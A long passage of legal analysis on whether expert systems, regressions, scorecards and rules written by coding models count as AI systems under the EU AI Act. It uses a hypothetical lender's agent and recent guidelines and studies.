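In paragraph 39, the Commission includes expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. Developers of such a program encode doctors' knowledge as rules, for instance that a fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis. An inference engine, a general procedure for applying rules, matches them to a patient's symptoms, and the conclusion of one rule can trigger another. The program learns nothing from data. The Commission describes such systems as learning from knowledge that human experts encoded, which is a very loose use of the word "learn".

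In paragraph 48, the Commission gives a chess program that uses minimax as an example of a system outside the definition. Minimax looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the one with the best outcome if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. It usually can't search to the end of the game, so programmers add a heuristic evaluation function, a formula that scores a position, for example by counting nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. The Commission explains that classical heuristic systems apply predefined rules and that this program needs no prior learning from data.

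Each of those reasons applies equally to the medical program. People wrote the diagnostic rules and the values of the chess pieces, and neither program learned from data. Both also reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance, and the chess program probably does so more often. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI approaches, and minimax is a standard search method. The OECD explainer discusses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an AI system. According to the explainer, engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of the game, but its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how the game might continue.

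The guidelines are also unclear about which medical expert systems count as AI. Paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, but doesn't explain how they differ from the ones in paragraph 39.

Data Protection Report suggests that the guidelines exclude systems that use basic rules and include those that use complex rules, whether or not people defined the rules. This would explain why a spreadsheet is excluded and an expert system is included, but not how the guidelines classify the chess program. The blog concludes that the examples lack an obvious underlying logic, and that the guidelines have "replicated and magnified" the contradictions of recital 12.

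Logic is therefore not exempt just because people wrote it by hand. If the lender's employees wrote ten fixed thresholds, the program would look like basic data processing and probably fall outside the Act's definition. If they wrote several hundred rules about income, employment and debt, and an inference engine chained them into a judgment, the program would look much more like the systems described in paragraph 39.

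### Learned formulas that may also be out

The exclusions in paragraphs 41 to 51 include some systems that learn from data. The Commission accepts that these systems can infer, but "in a narrow manner", with limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their output. One group is simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. A second group helps with optimization or scientific computing. For example, a weather model may use machine learning to approximate clouds and turbulence faster, and a satellite operator may use it to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth. According to paragraph 45, this second group is excluded because its adjustments improve computing performance and do not change a decision-making model "in an intelligent way".

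The most important example for a lender is logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for estimating a probability. A credit score might work like this:

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

s = a + b × (debt ÷ income) + c × (missed payments)

The formula turns any value of s into a probability between 0 and 1. An algorithm sets the weights a, b and c so that the predictions fit the lender's past loans as well as possible. The model fits on two lines, but its behavior is learned, because no person decides how much a missed payment should count.

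Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude regression itself or only tools that accelerate it. Data Protection Report considered the broader exclusion a real possibility and expected financial firms to welcome it, since many credit scores would then not be subject to the high-risk duties.

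The Irish Council for Civil Liberties rejected that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (ICCL, 2025), published a day after the February version. Relying on the distinction in paragraph 45, the Council argues that a regression used to decide whether someone is eligible for public benefits adjusts a decision-making model, so it falls under the Act. The same argument would cover a regression used to decide on loans. This is a reasonable reading of paragraphs 42 and 45 together, although a lender could answer that paragraph 42 mentions regression and makes no exception for decisions about people.

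ICCL also objects to the reasons behind the exclusions. Recital 12 distinguishes inference from basic data processing by "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of the three should be enough. The Commission concedes that the excluded models can infer, yet denies that they go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this bizarre, because a system's age has no bearing on whether it infers. The Commission excludes the simple predictors because of their performance, although it admits that they may technically rely on machine learning. All of these passages are still in the July text.

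If the wider reading of paragraph 42 is right, a lending formula with weights learned from past loans would not count as an AI system, but a hand-written expert system that judges the same applicants would, which is a strange result. Whether people wrote the rules or they were learned from data does not predict how the Commission classifies its examples.

### "Solely" and "at any stage"

The exclusion in recital 12 refers to who determined the rules. A rule file that people mostly wrote might qualify if the recital didn't say "solely", but with that word, a single rule from another source seems enough to lose the exclusion. The rule file in version A would qualify, although version A as a whole would not, since it also depends on a language model. The file in versions C and D would not qualify, because no person chose its conditions. Whether the file in version B qualifies depends on what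 it means to define a rule. The coding model wrote each condition, but the content came from a human policy and an employee approved the result.

Recital 12 excludes programs whose rules were defined by people alone. A program outside that group must still infer to count as an AI system. Some programs may fall outside the exclusion and still not infer, and model-written code could be among them.

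Paragraph 46 of the guidelines is stricter. The Commission exempts basic data processing that follows "fixed human-programmed rules" and involves no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". The lifecycle includes the building phase, and a coding agent that extracts lending conditions from thousands of past loans seems to be learning in that phase. On a literal reading, then, version D doesn't qualify for this exemption.

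But the literal reading makes the exemption too narrow. One of the Commission's examples of basic data processing is a database query for all customers who bought a certain product in the last month. If an employee asked a coding assistant to write that query, no human would have programmed the rule, and a language model would arguably have done some reasoning while writing it. The query would then lose the exemption, even if it were identical to one the employee could have typed.

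The Commission probably did not intend this result. It could avoid it by treating the coding assistant as a tool with its own lifecycle, like a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. The query would then fall outside the definition, but so would version D, whose conditions came from data and not from anyone's request for a particular rule. To separate the two cases, the Commission would need to say which uses of a coding model count as learning within the new system's building phase.

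Neither recital 12 nor the guidelines address rules written by a language model. The guidelines mention modern language models in two places, as systems that learn to predict the next token and as systems that generate content such as text or images. Code is text, so a program written by a coding model would presumably count as content. That confirms that the coding model is an AI system, but leaves open whether the program is one too.

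The Commission writes in paragraphs 61 and 62 that whether a system counts depends on its "specific architecture and functionality", and that no automatic determination or exhaustive list is possible. The Linklaters lawyers accept that no definition could draw a bright line, but they think the Commission could have been more practical, for example by presuming for now that only certain technologies, such as machine learning, count. They see little clarity in the term "logic-based", since all computer programs use logic.

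They also doubt that the uncertainty matters much. In their view, the technology behind the most heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, and for other uses the question is largely academic. This is true of versions A to C. Version D is an exception, because lending is a high-risk use and a list of conditions is very simple software. Data Protection Report recommends checking whether the Act regulates the use before checking whether the program is an AI system. The lender would still need to do the second check, because the Act regulates lending.

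### What changed in 2026, and which duties apply when

The Digital Omnibus left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged, so these questions remain open. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no edits to that article. The amendment did revise the definition of "safety component" and add definitions of two classes of smaller company. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission has not replaced its guidelines, and its *AI Act* page still refers readers to them.

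The Omnibus also added Annex XIV to the Act, which bears indirectly on the definition. The annex lists codes for the kinds of AI system that an outside assessment body is competent to examine. One code covers AI systems based on symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems, and "search and optimisation". Another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". No code covers software that an AI system wrote. The annex serves administrative purposes, and its codes apply only to programs that already count as AI systems. Still, it implies that some AI systems work by search, which makes the exclusion of the chess program harder to defend.

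The larger change was to the timetable. The dates below come from the text of the Omnibus and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The definitions, the duty to promote staff knowledge of AI, and the first eight prohibited practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, and most rules on governance and penalties |
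| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and broader enforcement |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
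| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU product legislation |

The high-risk duties for Annex III were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. Legislators postponed them largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

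Some duties already affect the lender. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that interactive AI systems must now tell users they are dealing with AI. This would apply to the lender's agent if it answers applicants' questions. The lender must also take steps to help its employees understand AI. The heavier duties for systems that assess creditworthiness begin on December 2, 2027.

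Under the amended Article 111, systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them unless their designs later undergo "significant changes", although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender that starts using version D before the duties begin and never changes it could avoid them indefinitely, even if a court decides that version D is an AI system. Version C's exemption is less certain because its coding agent rewrites the rule file every month, and the Omnibus does not specify whether a new set of lending rules counts as a significant change in design.

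## The view that the whole agent is one AI system

On one view, an agent with a learned part is a single AI system that includes its rules, tools and prompts as well as the model. The AI Act's duties apply to systems, and Nannini and colleagues write that the Act "regulates AI systems, not architectural patterns". The lender's agent also acts as a unit when it handles an applicant: the model reads the payslip, a rule compares debt with income, and a tool sends the offer.

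The best reason for this view is that the parts depend on each other, as the lender's debt limit depends on the income figure that the model extracts. Many of the safeguards are also outside the model. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes email, which should have read-only access to the inbox regardless of its prompt. If the law covered only the model, the lender would have to show that the agent is safe without counting the safeguards in the surrounding code.

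### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short page on a help site, is the closest thing to an official position. The Commission writes that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do.

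The Commission relies on recital 97, under which a model becomes an AI system only when it has further components, such as a user interface. An agent typically combines a general-purpose model with some kind of interface, so it is an AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

The model also keeps its own legal status inside the agent. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The model's provider has duties such as supplying technical documentation, and the agent's provider has the duties for high-risk systems if the use is high-risk.

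All this makes the agent an AI system, but it doesn't determine which parts belong to the agent. The Commission's page mentions an interface as a component but doesn't discuss the prompts, the rule files or a credit bureau's database.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Sun and colleagues offer a more detailed boundary, based on a review of existing definitions. They manually reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, international organizations, standards bodies and non-profits. They also searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word like "definition" or "taxonomy" appears within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept 37 of the 896 papers this search returned. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, with some counted twice. The academic search covered only texts in English, so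 the results lean towards Europe and the OECD countries.

Most of the official definitions derive from the OECD's, which drew on a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig. In 2019 the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of the outside world that a system consults. By 2024 the word meant the core component that makes the inferences, although Sun and colleagues find five different descriptions of a model in that year's memorandum.

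Their own working definition is narrower, since it counts only trained parameters and the architecture that runs them as the model. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. To decide whether something belongs to the model, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it is made of trained parameters. Applied to the lender's agent, the test gives these results:

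| Part | Example at the lender | In the model? | In the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The language model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Extra weights trained on old loan letters | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | "Get a credit report before making any offer" | No | Yes, if stored with the agent |
| Input | The loan application | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Policy documents that the agent searches | No | Yes, if built into the agent |
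| Filter written as rules | A block on letters that contain account numbers | No | Yes |
| Trained filter | A detector of abusive messages | Yes | Yes |
| Tool without trained parameters | The credit-bureau query | No | Open |

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that developers train while keeping the original weights frozen. It can't do anything alone, so Sun and colleagues count it and the original weights as one model. Retrieval means looking up documents and adding them to the prompt, and the documents are data rather than parameters. The lender therefore changes the model if it trains an adapter on its letters, but changes only the system if it writes thirty pages of new instructions, even if the instructions alter the agent's behavior far more.

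The system's boundary is less settled. Sun and colleagues say in their text that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, but their summary tables mark it as not a component. The whole-agent view holds only if the prompt is a component, since otherwise the lender's standing instructions fall outside both the model and the system. Sun and colleagues also explicitly leave open whether an agent's tools and the data it retrieves belong to the system.

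### The lender's four versions

In versions A, B and C, the rule file is part of the AI system along with the language model, regardless of who or what wrote the rules. If employees wrote forty conditions in version A, and the coding agent derived the same forty from loan data in version C, both files have the same status. From December 2027 the lender will have to show that the whole agent is accurate and robust, so a threshold that a person chose badly will count against the lender as much as a misread payslip. This seems right from the applicant's side, because a wrong refusal does the same harm whichever part caused it.

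Testing the whole agent is hard, though. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps can take up to *k*ⁿ paths. With six tools and eight steps, that is about 1.7 million. Many of those paths make no sense for a loan, and a workflow with a fixed order avoids most of them, but no lender could test every path of an agent that chooses its own steps.

Version D has no trained parameters, so under the working definition of Sun and colleagues it contains no model that would bring the rest of the program under the Act. Nannini and colleagues also place deterministic, rule-based automation outside the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" is in scope.

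Version D could be brought back in under a broader definition of a model. Sun and colleagues limit their working definition to neural networks, but their definition for AI in general covers any computational construct that makes inferences and forms the reasoning core of a system. The OECD's 2024 memorandum lists decision trees among AI models, and version D's rule file could easily be a decision tree. But if a list of conditions counts as a model because it is the core of the program, so does a list of ten thresholds that an employee typed, which recital 12 was meant to exclude. Separating the two lists requires another criterion, such as where the conditions came from.

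Sun and colleagues recommend that lawmakers who want to cover programs without an identifiable model add an explicit provision, rather than interpret the existing wording more broadly. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but only for programs that already count as AI systems. A lender could therefore move from version C to version D by replacing its letter-reading model with a web form, and leave the Act's scope while refusing the same applicants under the same rules.

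### Listing what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should start from what its agent does, not from how it is built, because agents built the same way can face very different rules. They see the provider's basic task as listing every action the agent can take in the outside world, along with the data it handles, the other systems it uses and the people it may affect. For example, a language model that calls tools may be high-risk if it screens job applications but subject only to transparency duties if it summarizes meeting notes.

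To build the inventory, the provider goes through the agent's tools and asks four questions about each:

- Does it process personal data?
- Does it interact with a connected product, such as a smart meter, or a related service?
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance?

Each "yes" points to another EU law, beginning with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for personal data. The lender's credit-bureau query involves both personal data and a regulated sector, whether the model requested the query or a fixed rule triggered it. Identifying these laws therefore doesn't require deciding which part of the agent is "the AI".

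This is a sensible way to find most of the lender's obligations, but it can't replace asking whether the product meets the definition of an AI system, which is the first step in Nannini and colleagues' own compliance sequence. Versions C and D would have nearly the same inventory of actions, apart from reading letters and payslips, and the GDPR would apply to both. The inventory doesn't show why the AI Act should cover one and not the other.

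### Shared tools, separate engines and split products

Suppose a company runs an affordability calculator that is called by agents from fifty lenders and also used by human brokers through a website. If an agent's tools belong to its system, the calculator is part of fifty AI systems, but not when a broker uses it. Its operator has no clear place in the Act because, as Nannini and colleagues note, outside tool operators are neither model providers nor AI system providers. The Act does require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. But an agent that finds new tools while running may call one whose operator has never heard of the lender and so has no such agreement with it.

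When a lender's agent uses a calculator run by another company, it makes more sense to count the connection as part of the lender's AI system than to count the calculator itself. The system would then include the data the agent sends, the permissions it has and what it does with the answer. The lender would have to check that the answers are good enough for its loans, and the calculator's operator would not become an AI provider because a customer connected an agent.

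A rule engine sold separately is similar. The engine is a general program that applies whatever rules a customer loads. One customer may use it to calculate shipping fees, while the lender loads its credit rules and connects a language model. On the whole-agent view, the lender's copy is now part of an AI system and the other customer's is not, although the two copies are identical. This is less strange than it sounds, because the duties concern what the lender assembled. Sun and colleagues make a related point about companies that sell a model bundled with filters: the packaging doesn't change what the parts are. For them, the question that matters to a regulator is whether a part is a separable unit with its own actor in control. Here the vendor controls the engine, but the lender controls the rules and the combination. (An engine that comes with hundreds of expert rules might be an AI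 system without any help from the lender.)

It is harder to treat the whole agent as one AI system when several firms supply parts that are each AI systems. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent that delegates work to three specialist agents. This could be one AI system if the specialists work only as internal parts, or four if they are sold independently. The number of systems determines how many conformity assessments (the checks that a high-risk system must pass before release) are required.

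The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address part of this problem by treating some combinations of AI systems as one. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), if several AI systems form a larger one and each one's output influences decisions, the combination counts as a single system for high-risk classification. This would cover, for example, a set of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the aim as preventing circumvention. Without this rule, the firm whose product reads payslips could argue that the product only does preparatory work, which Article 6(3) can exempt from the high-risk category. Enzai, a compliance company, quotes the draft as removing that exemption if the overall system influences "key aspects of the decisions".

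The draft rule supports the whole-agent view, but it concerns classification as high-risk and doesn't by itself determine how many providers or assessments there are. It also combines AI systems with other AI systems. If one firm's model extracts the income and another firm's hand-written program makes the decision, the program may not be an AI system, and it is then unclear whether the rule combines the two. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, reads the draft as covering "multiple components" that jointly influence a decision, which would include the program. The guidelines are not binding, although national authorities are expected to follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

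In the last case, a lender's rules refuse an application, and a language model only turns the result into a polite letter. If the rules and the model are one system, that system assesses creditworthiness and has a learned part, so it looks high-risk. If they are separate systems, the language model is an AI system subject to light legal duties, and the rules are ordinary software.

The draft's emphasis on influence favors counting two systems here, because every decision would be the same without the model. The lender could check this by running last year's applications with the model switched off. It would also have to confirm that the model only does the wording. If the model chooses which of four reasons to mention, an applicant may never learn that a missing payslip was the problem, and so have less chance of correcting the refusal, even though the decision itself is unchanged.

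### A small model in a large rule system

The main objection to the whole-agent view is that adding a trivial model can make a large body of ordinary software part of an AI system. For example, a lender might have 4,000 credit rules, written by its employees over twenty years, and add a small model that sorts incoming mail by language. If one learned component is enough to make the whole system AI, all 4,000 rules are now part of an AI system used for lending. If the lender removes the mail sorter, they become ordinary software again, though no loan decision has changed at either point. A cautious lender might then avoid a useful model just to keep its old rules outside the Act.

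The usual reply is that being classed as an AI system brings few obligations. In the copy of the definition guidelines on lcbackerblog, the Commission writes that "the vast majority of systems" will face no requirements under the Act, even if they meet the definition. The Linklaters lawyers in Conventus Law call the Act "inch wide; mile deep". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk. For an agent that schedules meetings, counting a few hundred rules as part of the AI system would add almost no compliance work.

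That reply doesn't help the lender, because its use is on the high-risk list. It is also weaker for companies that sell general-purpose agents. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Commission's draft to mean that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer is not enough if the materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

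The light duties have also drawn criticism. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act recognizes large-scale risks in general-purpose models but does too little about the systems through which those risks cause harm. Such a system can escape meaningful oversight unless it falls into a listed high-risk category. The light duties that make a broad definition tolerable for a meeting scheduler therefore also apply to some far more consequential agents.

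A more convincing answer is to limit the system to the parts whose outputs jointly affect the decision, instead of including everything the lender has connected. The mail sorter would then stay separate from the 4,000 rules, unless it sent some applicants' letters to a queue with different treatment. A model that reads payslips would bring the rules into the system, because they use its income figures. This approach fits the Commission's draft better and still covers the credit rules in versions A to C. It takes more work, since the lender has to trace where each model's output goes, and it no longer supports the simple claim that one learned component is always enough to make the whole agent an AI system. Version D still falls outside, because none of its rules use the output of a running model.

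## The view that the origin of a rule decides

Another view is that a rule is learned if a machine derived it, even if the rule ends up as a readable line of code that never changes again. On this view, the lender's rule file is ordinary software if employees chose its forty conditions, but it is learned if a coding agent extracted the same forty from past loans. In the second case, version D remains an AI system after the lender has switched off the language model.

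On this view, a rule counts as learned if a machine produced it. But a system may fall under the EU AI Act without learned rules, since the European Commission also includes some expert systems whose rules people wrote.

### The legal case

Recital 12 excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons". When an algorithm searches thousands of loans and returns an income threshold of 3,332.50, no person has defined that threshold in any ordinary sense. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), describes inference as creating output "without being bound solely by human-defined rules". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) makes the same distinction using the example of software that decides asylum cases. Such software is outside the Act if it applies a set of rules that people defined, because it doesn't infer how to decide, but inside if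 it does infer this.

The recital also mentions a capability to "derive models or algorithms" and techniques that enable inference "while building an AI system". The European Commission concludes in its guidelines that inference includes the building phase. Its list of AI techniques includes inductive logic programming, in which a program constructs logical rules that fit the examples it receives. Given enough past loans, such a program would produce readable, fixed logic like version D. The inclusion of this technique is probably the best evidence for the origin view in the guidelines, although the Commission doesn't discuss what happens when the finished rules run alone.

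The drafting history gives this view some further support. *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2023) quotes the 2021 proposal, which set an explicit origin test by covering software "developed with" one of the listed techniques. The Council's compromise text of November 2022 added the phrase about natural persons, and the Council's commentary still described systems "developed through" machine learning or logic-based approaches. The final Article 3(1) drops such wording and requires that the system "infers", in the present tense, which an opponent can fairly read as a change of mind by the legislators.

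An opponent can also object that version D derives nothing because the coding agent, a separate program, did the deriving. This objection would also apply to the Commission's spam filter, since one program does the training and another sorts the mail. If having a separate training program were enough to disqualify a system, hardly any model with fixed weights would count as an AI system.

### Five levels of inference

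Data can determine a single number in a formula or the whole set of rules, so origin is a matter of degree. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), both at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, divide this range into five levels in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* They ask how far data shaped the form of the mapping from inputs to outputs. For a lender, this mapping turns an application into a score or a decision. Level 3 has two parts. The lending examples below illustrate their categories.

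| Level | What comes from the data | Example at a lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | Nothing | An employee writes "refuse if debts exceed 40% of income" |
| 1: parametric adaptation | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression finds the weight of a missed payment |
| 2: structural selection | The choice among options that people listed | A program picks the six most useful of ten facts about applicants |
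| 3a: explicit construction | The rules themselves | A decision tree finds the thresholds and the order in which to apply them |
| 3b: implicit construction | A structure that nobody can write out as rules | A program compares each applicant with the 20 most similar past borrowers |
| 4: representational construction | The features as well as the mapping | A neural network reads bank statements and forms its own measures of risk |

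Poretschkin and Naeven are certain that level 0 falls outside the Act's definition, and conclude that systems at levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer. They leave levels 1 and 2 open, mainly because the Commission's paragraph on regression is confusing. If that paragraph excludes regression, level 1 falls outside the definition. But one could also say that fitting a formula to past loans derives a model from data, which would bring level 1 inside.

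Other readers of the paragraph lean towards including regression. ICCL argues that a regression used to decide about people is within the Act, which in effect draws the line below level 1. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada (2026) thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude tools that speed up the calculation of a regression, not regression itself.

The border between levels 2 and 3 is also gradual. Suppose a program may place thresholds only at whole numbers between 0 and 100. It has 99 options with one threshold and 4,851 with two, so it is choosing from a list that someone could have written. With fifty thresholds, it has about 5 × 10²⁸. Poretschkin and Naeven accept that a program with one or two such thresholds doesn't reach level 3. A very short rule file might therefore be at level 2 even if a machine set every number in it.

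### Two scorecards from the same borrowers

To test the levels, Poretschkin and Naeven used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to build two credit scorecards that predict which borrowers will fall more than 90 days behind. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each fact, such as monthly income or the number of late payments, and adds them up. For both cards, the researchers removed age and number of dependents on ethical grounds, built the card on 70% of the records and kept the other 30% for testing.

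The cards differ in how they divide each fact into bins, such as incomes from 3,000 to 5,000. For the semi-automated card, a decision-tree algorithm chose the cut points. It measures how mixed a group of borrowers is by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of borrowers with each outcome. If 20 out of 100 borrowers defaulted, the entropy is 0.72. A cut by late payments might leave 2 defaulters among the 50 borrowers who were never late and 18 among the other 50. The average entropy of the two halves is 0.59, a gain of 0.13. The algorithm looks for the cut with the largest gain, then repeats the search within each part.

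The researchers limited this search to bins that each contained at least 5% of the borrowers, and the risk generally had to move in one direction, so that a higher income couldn't count against an applicant. A program then added facts to the card one at a time until the next one would have improved the predictions too little to be worth including.

For the manual card, Poretschkin and Naeven started from tables that showed the default rate in bins of equal size, moved the bin boundaries by hand, and dropped any fact whose bins they couldn't explain intuitively. On both cards, logistic regression then determined the points.

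They place the first card at level 3a, because an algorithm constructed its bins from data, and the second at level 1, because only the points came from an algorithm. Someone who looked only at the finished regression formula would miss this difference. The placements rely on a rule, which they admit to having introduced "tacitly", that the component with the highest level determines the level of the whole system.

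The two cards were almost equally accurate. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The semi-automated card reached 0.8517 and the manual card 0.8502, a difference of 15 pairs in 10,000. The gap was somewhat wider on average precision, which is more informative when defaults are rare, with 0.3737 for the semi-automated card and 0.3602 for the manual one. The researchers report only one split of the data into building and test records, so even the wider gap could be partly luck.

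For late payments, both methods produced the same bins and almost the same points:

| Fact about the borrower | Bin | Semi-automated card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | None | 8 | 8 |
| | One | −13 | −14 |
| | Two or more | −28 | −29 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | None | 3 | 3 |
| | One or more | −24 | −25 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | None | 6 | 6 |
| | One or more | −36 | −35 |

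Counts of late payments are whole numbers and mostly small, so there are few places to divide them into bins. The cards agree less on facts that can be divided in more places. For income, the algorithm made nine bins and the researchers made six. A borrower who has used 88% of the available credit loses 23 points on one card and 15 on the other. Since 20 points double the odds of repayment, the estimated odds differ by about a third. Each card uses six facts, and only five of them appear on both.

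Some applicants would do better under one card than under the other, but a lender would have little reason to prefer either for its accuracy. If the Act separates level 1 from level 3, one card is a high-risk AI system and the other is ordinary software.

### What a human edit changes

Two neighboring income bins on the semi-automated card, covering about 3,300 to 4,600 together, both give −3 points, so an expert would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven say the card would stay at level 3a, because the merged bin still comes from the algorithm's structure. But they say replacing the algorithm's cut points with the expert's own would "destroy" the capability to infer.

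The researchers' second conclusion is a bit too strong by their own criteria. If the highest component counts, replacing the income bins achieves nothing while the algorithm still sets the bins for credit use. Even if the expert replaced every bin, a program would still have chosen which facts to include, which is level 2, and the researchers leave that level open.

The manual card also relies on data more than its level suggests. The researchers looked at default rates for the same borrowers before they set each boundary, and they adjusted the boundaries to improve a statistical measure of how well the bins separate defaulters from the rest. They still put this step at level 0 because human reasoning determined the result. Their levels therefore depend on who or what did the searching, not just on how much the data influenced the rule. That fits the recital's wording about natural persons.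 But an expert who discarded the algorithm's bins for late payments and started again would quite likely choose the same bins, and the same rule would then no longer count as machine-made.

### Applying the levels to model-written rules

Poretschkin and Naeven limit their framework to systems that learn from data and don't discuss rules written by a language model, so placing the lender's four versions on their scale is an extrapolation.

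Version C is the easiest to place. Its coding agent builds conditions from loan outcomes, and nobody specified those conditions in advance, so the rule file belongs at level 3a with decision trees. The agent as a whole is at level 4 because a language model also reads the documents. When the lender removes that model to create version D, the system drops only to level 3a, because the conditions still come from the loan data even though the computer no longer runs anything learned in the usual sense. The game-playing programs in AutoHarness would still have a machine origin for the same reason.

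Version A's rule file is at level 0, whatever model runs beside it. Version B is disputed because a coding model translated a credit policy that people wrote, and it isn't obvious that anyone or anything inferred a rule for this system. Perhaps only the coding model made inferences, as it does whenever it produces text.

The answer depends on how much the policy left open. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which a person writes an unambiguous specification, a language model writes the code, and other programs verify it. Because the specification fully determines what the code means, a programmer almost never needs to read the code and can regenerate it at any time. If the lender's policy were that exact, the coding model would contribute nothing to the decision, and the file would stay at level 0.

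Credit policies are rarely that exact. One might limit debts to 40% of income, which leaves little to interpret, and also require "stable employment". A coding model has to turn that phrase into something a computer can check, and might write "at least 12 months with the same employer". The 12 came from the model's training rather than from anyone at the lender, much like the 10 mines assumed in the Minesweeper program. The debt limit has a human origin and the employment rule only partly does, so it makes more sense to classify version B rule by rule than to give the whole translation one label.

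### Does the coding model's inference pass to its product?

Poretschkin and Naeven look at the whole workflow, which suggests that the origin of a rule is decisive. Automatic binning isn't an AI system by itself, because it makes no prediction or decision, but it counts once it shapes the scorecard. A coding agent that shapes a lending program seems to play the same role.

The levels are better applied to the finished rules, according to what the data contributed to them. Taken literally, the rule that the highest component counts would put every program that a coding model typed at level 4, because language models are at level 4. That would include a database query that an employee could have written in a minute. If a very advanced model only copies out a threshold that an employee chose, it has contributed nothing to the threshold.

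The case is harder when the model supplies the content but sees no data about the task. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes a design that keeps the data itself away from the language model, which writes source code for the analysis instead of producing the results. Suppose the lender used this design and asked for sensible credit rules. The model might know that the records contain incomes and missed payments, but it would never see a loan. The thresholds would come from the model's weights, and no past default would have influenced them.

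A narrow version of the origin view would count only content derived from data collected for the system, which would exclude this file. A broad version would count any substantial content that no person specified. The broad version fits the law better, because Recital 12 refers to deriving algorithms "from inputs or data", and a prompt is an input. The narrow version would also perversely let a lender escape the Act by giving its coding model less data. But the broad version is harder to limit, because coding models fill small gaps in almost everything they write.

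### When the same code has two origins

The most obvious problem with the origin view is that two identical files can have different legal status. Software like version D already exists. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the code for a business workflow once and then has no part in controlling it. Fixed code handles the branches and retries, though it may still call a model for a narrow task such as extracting fields from a document. The code must pass security checks, syntax checks, test runs and output checks before it is used. *Metadata-Driven AI* argues for such designs on the grounds that an analyst can read, test and correct the code, and that any remaining error is an ordinary programming error. If so, an inspector seems to have little reason to care whether a person or a model wrote it.

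A supporter can reply that origin affects what is likely to be wrong with a rule. An employee who writes a condition usually has a reason for it and can be asked what it was. A derived condition may be there only because it fitted past borrowers, and a reader can't tell from the condition whether the pattern makes sense or whether the records it came from were any good. The Act's duties on data quality address this problem.

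The semi-automated scorecard gives 3 points to an applicant whose monthly income is missing and none to one with an income of 6,000. Taken at face value, it rewards applicants for leaving the field blank. Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but the manual scorecard does the same, with 2 points for a missing income and none for 6,000, because the points on both cards came from the data. This supports closer checks on anything derived from data, but not placing one card inside the Act and the other outside it.

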